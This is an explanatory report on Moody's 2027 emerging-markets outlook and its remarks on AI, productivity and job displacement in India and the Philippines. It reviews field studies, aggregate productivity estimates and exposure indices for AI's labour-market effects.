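# Moody's on AI, productivity and jobs in emerging markets (November 2026)

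## What Moody's said about AI in its outlook for 2027

On 12 November 2026, Indian newspapers reported on the Global Emerging Markets outlook for 2027 from Moody's Ratings, a credit rating agency that assesses how likely governments, banks and companies are to repay what they borrow. Moody's said that AI could raise productivity but also put jobs at risk in emerging economies that do a lot of software and outsourcing work. It added that neither effect is clearly visible yet, even in India and the Philippines.

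Knowledge of the wording comes from press quotations. The fullest are in the Daily Pioneer's *AI can bring productivity gains with job risks* (2026). A second account, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Boost Productivity With Impact on Jobs* (2026), shares whole sentences with it, so the two papers probably worked from the same wire story or press release, and their agreement adds little as confirmation. Between them they attribute four statements to Moody's:

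- AI could raise productivity in emerging markets where software, IT services or business process outsourcing (BPO) are large.
- AI could create a risk of job displacement in those same countries.
- India and the Philippines are potentially the most exposed emerging markets, and even there Moody's finds "no current clear illustration of either trend".
- Inadequate access to computing capacity, digital infrastructure and skills could increasingly determine how much most emerging markets gain from AI.

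The Daily Pioneer directly quotes the passage on productivity, displacement and the two countries, but paraphrases the sentence about computing capacity. Both papers word that sentence almost identically, so it is probably close to the original, though an editor may have chosen a word such as "inadequate" or "increasingly".

### Moody's Ratings and its outlooks

Moody's credit ratings run from Aaa, the strongest, to C, the weakest, and a borrower with a lower rating usually pays more interest. Baa3 is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and many cautious investors buy only debt rated at that level or higher. The Philippines is one step higher, at Baa2. India was rated Baa3 in Moody's previous emerging-markets outlook, whose text appears in Wealth and Society's *Domestic shifts and geopolitics shape emerging market stability in 2026* (2025). Moody's reported that it rated $6.6 trillion of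 debt in 2025. In the last quarter of that year, it rated more than $70 billion for companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, partly in connection with their AI investment programmes.

The emerging-markets outlook comes from Moody's Ratings. Its sister company, Moody's Analytics, sells economic forecasts, data and software and does not issue ratings. The two companies publish their views separately. *Europe 2026*, a Moody's Analytics slide deck by Ganguly, Teixeira Araujo and colleagues (2025), states that their views "do not reflect those of Moody's Ratings". Newspapers tend to shorten both names to "Moody's", which can mislead. In July 2026 Moody's Analytics forecast world growth of 2.5 per cent for 2026 and 2.8 per cent for 2027, which the Daily Pioneer reported under the headline *AI fuels 'K'-shaped global economy, says Moody's* (2026). In November Moody's Ratings forecast 2.6 per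 cent for 2026 and roughly the same for 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *穆迪：全球经济增长料在2027年企稳 油价明年中开始下降* (2026).

An annual outlook combines a forecast with commentary, and publishing one does not change any rating. Moody's *Global Macro 2026* (2025) describes the agency's outlooks as a view of the main forces shaping credit markets. Another general report from Moody's Ratings, *Six risks that could threaten credit in 2026* (2026), carries the notice "This publication does not announce a credit rating action". Competitors publish similar outlooks at the same time of year. Fitch, for example, set its 2027 outlook for sovereigns (national governments as borrowers) at "neutral" on 24 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Fitch sets neutral global sovereign outlook for 2027*.

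Moody's also uses the word "outlook" in a different sense when it rates borrowers. *Moody's affirms Philippines' Baa2 rating* (2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 the agency affirmed the country's rating with a "stable outlook", which means that it does not expect to change the rating soon. The agency also gives outlooks to whole groups of borrowers. In October it raised its outlook for sub-Saharan African countries to positive, citing reforms, strong commodity prices and easier access to financing, according to Polity's *Moody's turns positive on sub-Saharan African countries* (2026). The press accounts of 12 November mention no such step for India or the Philippines. The remarks on AI are commentary about the conditions in which Moody's will make ratings, and the agency did not announce a downgrade warning.

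### Emerging markets, IT services and outsourcing

An emerging market is, roughly, a middle-income economy whose bonds and shares foreign investors can buy. Moody's, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, each define the group differently. Moody's includes more than 100 sovereigns. Its outlook for 2026 ranged from the United Arab Emirates, which is rich and rated Aa2, to Lebanon, rated C, and included China, which Moody's called the technological leader of the group. A statement about "most emerging markets" therefore covers very different countries, and it can be true even if it is false for some of the largest.

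IT services means writing, running and maintaining software for client companies, often from another country. BPO means doing a client's routine office work from outside the client's company. Apollo's *Where Is the AI Jobs Shock?*, a note by an investment firm, lists call centres, IT support and back-office processing as examples. 黄 (2026), in *AI冲击亚洲外包产业*, a Chinese news report on outsourcing in Asia, adds data entry, invoices, complaints and document checking. If a British bank pays a firm in Bengaluru to maintain its payments software and another in Manila to answer its customers' calls, the first contract is IT services and the second is BPO. Statistics do not always separate the two. The Philippine industry, for example, reports a single total for information technology and business process management.

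Both countries earn a lot from this work. India's software services exports equal 5.2 per cent of GDP, up from 3.3 per cent before the pandemic, and its business services exports add another 3.3 per cent, according to figures from the bank ING reported in Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). The Philippine industry employed about 1.9 million people and took in $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

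That is why Moody's could write "even for India and the Philippines". The reasoning, which Apollo spells out, is that if AI were displacing white-collar work on a large scale, the effect should appear first where such work makes up a large share of employment. The lack of a clear signal in these two countries is therefore stronger evidence against large-scale displacement than it would be in, say, an oil exporter. How much stronger depends on whether the available figures would show a change if one had begun.

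When Moody's refers to countries with significant "exposures" to software and outsourcing, it means that these industries make up a large part of the economy. Economists who study AI and jobs usually use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's or industry's tasks that AI could perform or assist with. A country with a large outsourcing industry whose tasks AI handles badly is highly exposed in the first sense but much less so in the second. Calling India and the Philippines the most exposed countries combines the two meanings, and the quotations contain no measure of either.

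### What the wording commits Moody's to

Moody's central statement is that AI "could both raise productivity and create displacement risks". The claim about jobs is hedged twice, because AI only "could" have an effect and that effect is itself only a risk. The statement would be correct whether AI cost no call-centre workers their jobs in 2027 or 100,000. The quoted passages give no size, date or probability for either effect. This caution is ordinary for an agency writing about more than 100 countries at once. It makes the sentence a poor forecast, but lenders can still use it to decide where to look.

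The productivity gains and displacement that Moody's links with "both" can result from the same change. If software lets each call centre agent handle twice as many calls, output per worker doubles. If the number of calls stays the same, the company needs half as many agents. Whether jobs are lost depends on how much new work arrives, which the quoted sentence doesn't specify.

The firmest claim in the passage is about the present. Moody's found "no current clear illustration" of "either trend", meaning productivity gains or job displacement, in these countries. Readers can check this against employment and output figures, and good evidence from either country could overturn it. But "clear" allows for partial or disputed signs, such as a hiring slowdown that might come from AI or from weak demand abroad, and "current" limits the finding to the time of writing. The lack of a clear productivity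 gain is disappointing, even if the passage reassures readers about jobs.

The paraphrase is less tentative about computing capacity, infrastructure and skills than it first appears. "Could increasingly determine" is tentative about the future, but "inadequate access" assumes that most emerging markets lack these things now, and "determine" gives them a deciding role, which "influence" would not. If the claim is right, a comparison of countries should show that those with better access gain more from AI and that the gap grows over time. The claim applies to most emerging markets, including many with hardly any call centres, so it concerns a different set of countries from the remarks on outsourcing.

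The newspapers dropped much of this caution. Deccan Chronicle's headline changed "could" to "can", added an unhedged "impact on jobs", and left out the lack of evidence. The Daily Pioneer's headline was more careful, keeping "job risks" and noting that the impact on India is not yet clearly visible. In their opening sentences, though, both papers wrote of AI "displacing jobs", where the quotation has "displacement risks". Their "not yet" also suggests that an effect is coming, which Moody's quoted words do not.

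### The rest of the outlook

AI was one subject among several, and probably not the most pressing for a lender. Moody's expected the largest emerging markets to grow about as fast in 2027 as in 2026, or somewhat faster if the conflict in the Middle East eased, the Daily Pioneer reported. Demand for commodities would support some metal and energy producers, while consumer spending and foreign investment would help elsewhere. Most governments would stabilise their debts despite higher interest rates, by restraining spending, raising revenue or both, but debt would rise in Brazil, China and India. In China and India, interest payments would add more to the debt than deficits would. Energy prices remained a strain. In its macroeconomic forecasts of the same week, the agency expected oil to stay near the top of a range of $90 to $110 a barrel before falling from the middle of 2027, according to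 金融界. Moody's also warned that rigid budgets could leave governments little room to respond to a further shock such as a record El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others. *Map reveals countries declaring emergencies over El Niño* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the current El Niño had reached "very strong" status by mid-November and that Fiji had declared a state of disaster over drought.

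In the companion outlooks it issued that month, Moody's discussed AI mostly as an investment boom. It expected AI spending to stay massive in 2027 while investors asked whether revenues and productivity gains justified it, according to Business Standard's *Higher financing costs to weaken global credit conditions in 2027* (2026). It also expected disruption to business models to become more visible, with some companies gaining from stronger demand and others losing the power to set prices. In its outlook for sovereigns, Moody's listed AI investment as one of the supports for world growth and disappointing returns on that investment as one of the risks. The boom can affect an emerging market through exports or share prices even if the country's own companies don't use AI much. The passage on India and the Philippines is instead about the effects of companies using AI.

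### The outlook of a year earlier

Moody's emphasis was different in November 2025, when it made AI and data centres one of four main themes in its emerging-markets outlook for 2026. Much of the text described construction. Moody's expected Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to gain as US-China tensions and rules on where data must stay moved new data centres out of China. It also wrote at length about Brazil, Mexico and Chile, and about the Gulf states' plans to become AI leaders. It was bolder about growth, too. The text in Wealth and Society reads "Early adopters will benefit", with no "could", and links their gains to productivity, investment and company earnings.

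Moody's also wrote in that outlook that AI had the potential to replace workers, including at call centres in emerging markets, but that for two to three years it would probably support employees and not fully replace them. It saw "limited evidence" of disruption to the earnings of large call-centre companies, but said smaller firms, including some in IT outsourcing, might struggle to pay for the continuous investment needed to keep up. The two-to-three-year period runs to late 2027 or 2028, so the finding of November 2026 fits the earlier expectation without yet confirming it. The earlier evidence concerned the profits of large companies, while the November finding concerned the economies of two countries. A company that replaces staff with software may report higher profits while the country loses jobs.

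Moody's had already expected the gains to be uneven, with technology widening differences between emerging markets and advanced economies, and among emerging markets themselves. It had named talent, infrastructure and regulatory readiness as weak points in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By 2026 it saw similar weak points, including computing capacity, in most emerging markets.

Some of the apparent shift from data centres to jobs may reflect what the press chose to report. Bernama's *EMERGING MARKET MACROECONOMIC, CREDIT CONDITION TO REMAIN RESILIENT IN 2026* (2025), the Malaysian news agency's summary of the earlier outlook, quoted the "strong growth opportunities" from AI and the data centres coming to Malaysia. It reduced the passage on call centres to a mention of "social risks". A year later, Indian papers picked out the sentences on software and outsourcing. Each reported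 what mattered most at home, so the 2027 outlook may well contain pages on data centres that the Indian papers did not quote.

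## What a productivity gain from AI is, and how large

Productivity is the amount of output people get from the work, equipment and other resources they use. Moody's said AI could raise it, but the quoted passages don't specify which of three gains the agency meant: a worker finishing one task faster, a company producing more per worker, or a whole economy getting more from all its workers, machines and buildings combined. Most experiments with AI measure the speed or quality of a single task, and those gains are often large, but estimates for whole economies are far smaller.

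### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by the number of workers, or by the hours they work. It rises when people work more effectively, but also when their employers simply give them more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves the equipment out. It is the part of growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth of labour) − (capital's share of income × growth of capital)

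Suppose output grows by 5 per cent in a year, the workforce by 1 per cent and the capital stock by 6 per cent, and wages make up 60 per cent of income. Extra labour then explains 0.6 points of the growth and extra capital 2.4 points, so TFP growth accounts for the remaining 2 points. Labour productivity grows by about 4 per cent, half of it from more capital per worker.

AI can work through either channel. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economics of AI, distinguishes between AI as an additional form of capital and AI that improves the use of existing resources, and only the second raises TFP. This matters for emerging markets because a country that builds many data centres may report higher output per worker even if its other companies work as before.

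### The customer-support study

The best-known workplace study of generative AI, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), followed 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Some 89 per cent of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. Some were employed by the company and others by outsourcing firms. Their customers were small American businesses, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes.

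The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, mostly between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, and the agent decided whether to use them. Training places were scarce, so members of the same team got access in different months. The researchers could therefore compare how agents' results changed after they got the tool with how results changed among colleagues who didn't have it yet. During the study, 1,636 agents used the assistant. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but the results were similar when the researchers allowed for this.

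Agents using the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour, or about 0.3 more on a base of two. They finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The gain varied widely among agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. After two months with the tool, a new agent did as well as one with more than six months' experience and no tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents, whose chats were given more weight in its training. Agents seem to have learned some of these methods, since those who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely were still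 faster when the software broke down.

The study used GPT-3, now an old model, so its 15 per cent figure doesn't show what current models can do in a call centre. It also tested an assistant for human agents rather than a system that answers customers on its own. It is still useful because it measured ordinary work over months, in one of the two countries Moody's named.

### Later field studies

A larger experiment in China shows how a gain on one step can almost vanish over a whole task. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the online retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support agents, chosen at random, for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant helped only at the start of a chat, by diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Agents with access identified the problem 8.2 per cent faster, but the whole chat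 became only 1.1 per cent shorter. Diagnosis took about 36 seconds of a chat of nearly eight minutes, and much of the rest was spent on steps the assistant didn't help with, such as getting a seller's approval for a refund. Agents also used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Customers gave slightly better ratings, but they came back with the same problem just as often, and quality fell among the best agents.

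The gain from AI also depends on what a company did before. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments in seven parts of a cross-border retail platform in 2023 and 2024. The effects on sales ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3 per cent. Tools that replaced a weak existing service raised sales more than tools that improved a good one.

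The best emerging-market evidence on AI tools from 2025 comes from Argentina, though from an online test rather than a workplace. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, partly to compare people with more and less education. Some worked with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It improved answers in both groups, but helped the less educated more and closed about three-quarters of the gap. Much of the gap returned when the assistant was taken away. The narrower gap could encourage a country short of graduates, as long as its workers have steady access to the tool.

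*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas's running review of the evidence, describes a five-month trial of a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Average revenue and profit didn't change significantly. Businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15 per cent, while those doing badly lost 8 to 10 per cent, the opposite of the pattern in customer support. An entrepreneur has to choose what to ask and judge the advice, whereas a call-centre agent gets a narrow question and a suggested answer.

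In the BIS bulletin *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) put the gains in such task-level studies at between 10 and 65 per cent. In software development, they found gains of 21 to 67 per cent for junior staff and 7 to 26 per cent for senior staff. The studies behind those ranges mostly tested tools from 2024 or earlier, on tasks whose output was easy to count.

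Gains for whole companies are much smaller so far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI, but shallowly, often by buying subscriptions. An earlier round of the survey, which Imas summarises, implied that AI had raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services and by about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing and low-skill services. Executives expected those effects to roughly double in 2026. They perceived larger gains than the revenue figures supported, perhaps because revenue takes time to arrive. Workers can misjudge the gains too. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them by 19 per cent. Coding tools have improved greatly since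 then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but the programmers' error is a good reason to prefer measured output to opinion.

### From one task to a whole economy

Economists usually get from tasks to an economy with a short multiplication. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, proposed the version that most later estimates use. As Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) explains, the effect on TFP depends on the share of economic activity that AI affects and on how much it cuts costs there:

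Gain in TFP ≈ affected tasks as a share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose outsourcing makes up 8 per cent of a country's GDP. This is close to the share for India's exports of software and business services, which is 8.5 per cent based on ING's figures. If AI affects half of the industry's tasks, it affects 4 per cent of GDP. If it cuts the cost of those tasks by a quarter, TFP rises by about 1 per cent.

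That is 1 per cent in total, not per year. If companies take ten years to adopt the tools, growth is about 0.1 percentage points higher in each of those years and then returns to its old rate, unless AI is applied to more tasks or becomes cheaper still. If only half the companies adopt the tools, the total is 0.5 per cent. An annual gain of 0.1 points would be very hard to see in the national accounts of a country growing by several per cent a year. Moody's finds no clear productivity gain in India or the Philippines, but this may only be because the gain is too small to show up in national figures, even if it is large inside the outsourcing companies.

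The multiplication leaves out several effects of the gain spreading through the economy. In *Miracle or Myth?*, a study from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) add the benefit that other industries get from buying cheaper services. They then subtract a loss known as the Baumol effect. If programming becomes cheap and customers want only a little more of it, workers and spending move towards services like haircuts and nursing, where AI helps less. Those industries become a larger part of the economy and slow its average productivity growth.

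Companies adopting AI first spend money and staff time on reorganising their work, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Imas also points to bottlenecks. A programmer who writes code twice as fast, for example, still has to wait for colleagues to review it.

### Why estimates for the whole economy differ

Gambacorta and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise TFP by 0.07 per cent a year as one of the lowest. Estimates in several other studies range from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Most of the gap comes from differences in the two numbers that are multiplied to produce the estimates.

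Acemoglu starts with the tasks that AI could in principle affect, which account for 18 to 19 per cent of the wage bill, according to *AI Economics* (2026), a comparison on a personal website. He then keeps only those that companies would find profitable to automate. In June 2026 he still estimated that these were about 5 per cent of all tasks and that automating them would raise TFP by about 0.55 per cent over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dividing 0.55 per cent by 5 per cent implies an average saving of about 11 per cent on those tasks.

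In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) assume that AI affects a larger share of tasks than Acemoglu does, and that the gain on each is larger. They assume a 30 per cent gain on each task that AI improves. They count 50 to 80 per cent of tasks as exposed in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software, and about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. They expect 30 to 60 per cent of American firms to use AI in their core business by 2034. As a round-number illustration, if 40 per cent of tasks are exposed and 40 per cent of firms adopt AI, it affects 16 per cent of the economy and raises productivity by 4.8 per cent over the decade. That is almost nine times Acemoglu's figure. Roughly half of the difference comes from the larger share of tasks and half from the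 larger gain on each.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, asked what would happen if AI followed the pattern of earlier technological revolutions. They also reran Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the experiments. The main results are not all directly comparable, because some studies report TFP and others report labour productivity, which also includes the effect of the extra investment that AI encourages.

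| Estimate | What it measures | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, as cited by Gambacorta and colleagues | TFP, United States | 0.07 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | TFP, United States | 0.25–0.6 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | Labour productivity, United States | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Labour productivity, United States and United Kingdom | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past revolutions | Aggregate productivity | 0.8–1.3 |

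None of these figures is for an emerging market, and most such countries have less of the office work that current AI does well.

Acemoglu's inputs came from experiments in 2022 and 2023, and AI is much more capable in 2026. *AI Economics* notes that people in those experiments worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, which saved them 17 to 38 per cent of their time. The AI company Anthropic estimated speed-ups of 9 to 12 times, a time saving of about 90 per cent, from conversations with its Claude models in late 2025. It put the effect on productivity at 1.8 points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failures and bottlenecks. Its speed-ups are probably too high for work in general, because the company sells the product and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well.

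Even so, the old saving of 11 per cent looks too low. If Acemoglu's 5 per cent of tasks became 50 per cent cheaper instead, the gain would be 2.5 per cent over a decade, or 0.25 points a year, the bottom of the OECD range. Better and cheaper tools should also make more than 5 per cent of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu has accepted part of this. He told The Washington Post, in a remark quoted by MIT News, that there was "an acceleration" around the turn of 2026, with AI agents much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. But he told Lichtenberg that most studies test easy, well-defined tasks, and that very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. The dispute has therefore moved from how much time AI saves on a task to how many tasks companies can hand over to it.

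The formula may also be too cautious. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that a company first automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The main gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. On that view, a formula that counts only a one-off saving misses years of later improvement. At the high end of the range, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projects economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, according to Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom.

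Actual results so far give only weak guidance on the size of the gain. American labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent in the year to early 2026, and Imas reads the latest figures as showing signs of AI. But one strong year is not enough to distinguish the effect of AI from other causes. AI News (2026) reported on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that AI had only modest effects on productivity over the previous three years.

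### Who keeps the gain when the customer is abroad

The formula measures how much an economy saves, but not who gets the money. In a country that sells its services abroad, the saving can go to the worker as higher pay, to the outsourcing firm as profit or to the foreign client as a lower price. The AI supplier, which is often foreign too, also takes a fee.

Bonuses give workers some claim on the gain. In the customer-support study, managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20 to 40 per cent of an agent's pay. Faster agents would earn more if the targets stayed the same, but not if the company raised them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no wage data, so they could not tell which happened. A Danish study that Imas describes had wage data for 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI. It found no effect on earnings two years after ChatGPT launched, and could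 rule out any effect larger than 2 per cent. Results for Danish office workers may not apply to Filipino call-centre agents, but this one suggests that saving time does not automatically raise pay.

How the outsourcing firm and its client split the saving from AI depends largely on their contract. If the client pays for each hour of an agent's time, it saves at once because faster work means fewer hours to bill. If it pays for each problem solved, the outsourcing firm keeps the saving until the contract comes up for renewal, when competitors with the same tools can offer a lower price. Since any firm can buy similar AI, the client probably ends up with most of the saving, unless the outsourcing firm offers something that others can't easily copy.

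In the earlier example, exports worth 8 per cent of GDP become 12.5 per cent cheaper to produce, which frees workers and equipment worth 1 per cent of GDP. If prices stay the same and those workers find equally productive jobs elsewhere, the country is 1 per cent richer. If the whole saving goes to clients, export revenue falls by 1 per cent of GDP, and the workers' output in their new jobs only makes up for that loss. If the workers also find no other work, the country is 1 per cent poorer, even though its outsourcing industry is more productive.

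Lower prices may also bring in more business. In this example, clients would have to buy about 14 per cent more for revenue to recover fully. Gambacorta and colleagues expect both effects: countries that import AI-intensive services may pay less, while those that specialise in industries exposed to AI may see stronger demand. They do not estimate how buyers and sellers would share the gain. TFP figures don't show this either, because they measure the volume of services at constant prices, so a country could report higher productivity even if its clients abroad kept the whole benefit.

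## Exposure, displacement and job loss

When AI lets fewer people do the same work, some workers may move to other tasks, some may find another employer, and some may end up without work. Phrases such as "jobs at risk" do not distinguish between these outcomes. Exposure refers only to work that AI could do or help with, while displacement is a fall in demand for workers in tasks that AI takes over. Job loss, in the strict sense, means that an employer dismisses a worker.

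A job can be highly exposed without any displacement. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes an imaginary Nigerian entrepreneur whose company writes software to predict harvest times. Good programmers are hard to find in Nigeria, and AI lets her small team build a first version quickly enough to show investors. AI can help with much of her programmers' work, but that makes each of them more valuable to her. If farmers buy the product, she will need more programmers.

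Displacement can also happen without layoffs. Suppose a call centre employs 1,000 agents, of whom 200 leave in a normal year. AI takes over enough calls that the company needs only 880 agents by the end of the year, so it hires 80 people instead of 200. Employment falls by 12 per cent and hiring by 60 per cent, but nobody is laid off. The 120 people who would otherwise have been hired lose out, but redundancy figures don't include them.

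### How economists measure exposure

Most exposure indices start from an official list of the tasks or abilities that each occupation requires. Workers, experts or an AI model then score how far AI could do each task. Researchers average these scores for each occupation, then average across occupations to get a figure for an industry or a country.

Suppose a claims clerk spends 40 per cent of the day entering data, which raters score at 0.9, and 40 per cent answering routine questions, scored at 0.7. The remaining 20 per cent goes on disputed claims, scored at 0.2. The clerk's job then scores 0.68. If half of an insurer's staff are clerks and the other half are inspectors whose job scores 0.2, the insurer scores 0.44.

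The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which the BIS uses, links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, to the abilities that American occupations require. Gambacorta and colleagues find that finance, education and information are the most exposed industries on this index, and construction, transport and agriculture the least. Farming makes up more of the economy in emerging markets than in advanced economies, and professional services make up less, so the typical emerging market is less exposed.

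Another widely used index comes from Eloundou and colleagues, a team led by researchers at OpenAI. They count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that, by this definition, about 80 per cent of American workers have jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, and 19 per cent have jobs in which at least half are.

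A high score on either index can mean that AI will help a worker or replace one. A judge and a telephone salesperson both work with words all day, so both jobs are exposed. In *Gen-AI* (2024), the IMF economists Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues therefore added a second measure, complementarity. It rates features of a job that make people likely to keep a human in charge, such as responsibility for others, how serious mistakes are and the need to deal with people face to face. Judges rate high and telephone salespeople low. The measure partly reflects what societies currently accept, so a job's complementarity could fall if customers or regulators came to trust machines more.

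The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, separates the two possibilities differently. For its latest index, *Generative AI and jobs* (2025), researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks from the Polish list of occupations. The workers gave 52,558 answers, about 18 per task. Experts reviewed the results, and an AI model helped extend the scores to nearly 30,000 tasks.

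The ILO index uses both the average score of an occupation's tasks and how much the scores vary. If every task in a job scores 0.6, AI can do a good part of all of them. If half the tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.3, the average is the same, but the employer still needs someone for the low-scoring tasks. The index sorts exposed occupations into four grades. AI is more likely to assist people in the lower two, where scores vary more, and to replace them in the upper two, which include many clerical jobs. An American study by Hampole and colleagues supports this approach. It found that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but was higher where exposure varied more between tasks.

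The ILO counts 34 per cent of jobs in high-income countries as exposed to AI, compared with 25 per cent in upper-middle-income, 20 per cent in lower-middle-income and 11 per cent in low-income countries. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applied the index to 135 countries, with India and the Philippines in the lower-middle-income group, and found that most of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from jobs that AI could automate. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI could automate 14.2 per cent of jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income countries. The shares of jobs it could make more productive are much closer, at 18.7 and 16.2 per cent.

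Gambacorta and colleagues argue instead that emerging markets have a larger share of workers in the low-skill clerical and cognitive jobs that AI can automate. The ILO data, which come from employment surveys, contradict this for emerging markets as a whole. The argument fits India and the Philippines better, because outsourcing moved many such jobs there from richer countries.

### What the scores cannot show

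An exposure score describes what AI could do, but companies may not use it that way. Merola, Ernst and colleagues point out in a research brief for the ILO that the scores leave out whether automation is profitable, how companies will reorganise work and how demand will respond. AI use varies far more between countries than exposure does. In April 2025, an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, according to the World Bank, although exposure was only about three times as high.

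The scores also depend on the rater. Yin and colleagues repeated the method of Eloundou and colleagues with three newer AI models as raters, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Lund and colleagues report that the ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. A country's exposure score can therefore change a lot with the choice of rater, even if its jobs stay the same.

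Studies differ on how closely the indices agree. The World Bank compared six measures from three research teams and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement. Frank and colleagues compared measures from a decade of research and found that many were only weakly correlated and some pointed in opposite directions. These results can both be right, because the World Bank's six measures are recent and use similar methods, while the older measures in Frank and colleagues' comparison covered other kinds of automation. Agreement among the recent measures may therefore partly reflect shared assumptions.

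Most indices also assume that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. Gmyrek and colleagues tested this with surveys of workers in 46 countries. In poorer countries, people in exposed occupations did less analytical work and more manual or routine work than people with the same titles in rich countries. A standard index therefore probably overstates the exposure of an office clerk in a provincial Indian town. The overstatement is smaller for a clerk in Bengaluru who processes claims for an American insurer, because that work is similar to what a clerk in the United States does.

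An exposure score also does not account for an industry's growth. The World Bank found that between 2012 and 2023, the most exposed industries' share of employment in developing countries rose, while the share of the least exposed, such as farming, fell. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the figures are weak evidence about today's AI. They do show why a country cannot predict employment by subtracting its exposed jobs from its total.

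### From output per worker to the number of jobs

Economists usually separate three effects of AI on the demand for workers. Machines take over tasks, which reduces demand. Lower costs can lead customers to buy more, which raises it. AI also creates new tasks for people, such as checking its answers or handling the cases it gets wrong. The first two effects fit into one line of arithmetic:

Change in employment = (1 + growth in the volume of work) ÷ (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1

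Suppose AI raises output per worker by 25 per cent. If the volume of work grows by 10 per cent, a company needs 1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88 times as many workers, and employment falls by 12 per cent. If the volume grows by 30 per cent, it needs 1.30 ÷ 1.25 = 1.04 times as many, and employment grows by 4 per cent. Employment stays the same only if the volume also grows by 25 per cent.

The same tool can therefore destroy jobs in one industry and create them in another. A bank's customers won't ring more often about lost cards just because calls are cheaper to answer, and they may ring less if the bank's app solves the problem first. In software, lower costs can bring in more work, since many companies have put off projects they couldn't justify paying for. The volume of work also depends on things unrelated to AI, such as the state of the American economy, so an industry can keep adding workers even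 as AI reduces the number it needs for each contract.

The speed of the change also matters. A fall of 12 per cent spread over three years is about 4 per cent a year, which an employer with high staff turnover can manage without layoffs. If output per worker rises by 25 per cent within a few months, there is little time for volume to grow to match.

New tasks make the effect on pay harder to predict. If AI supplies knowledge that used to take years to learn, companies can hire people with less experience. Employment may then rise while experienced workers lose the extra pay their knowledge used to earn.

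### When the work can move abroad

The volume of outsourced work depends on choices that clients make in other countries. A British bank can answer a customer with an employee at home, an agent in Manila or software. AI may make the software cheaper than the agent, in which case the work leaves the Philippines. It may also help the agent with language, local knowledge or technical detail, so that the bank sends abroad work it used to keep at home. Good machine translation could let workers serve customers whose language they don't speak, but it would also bring them new competitors.

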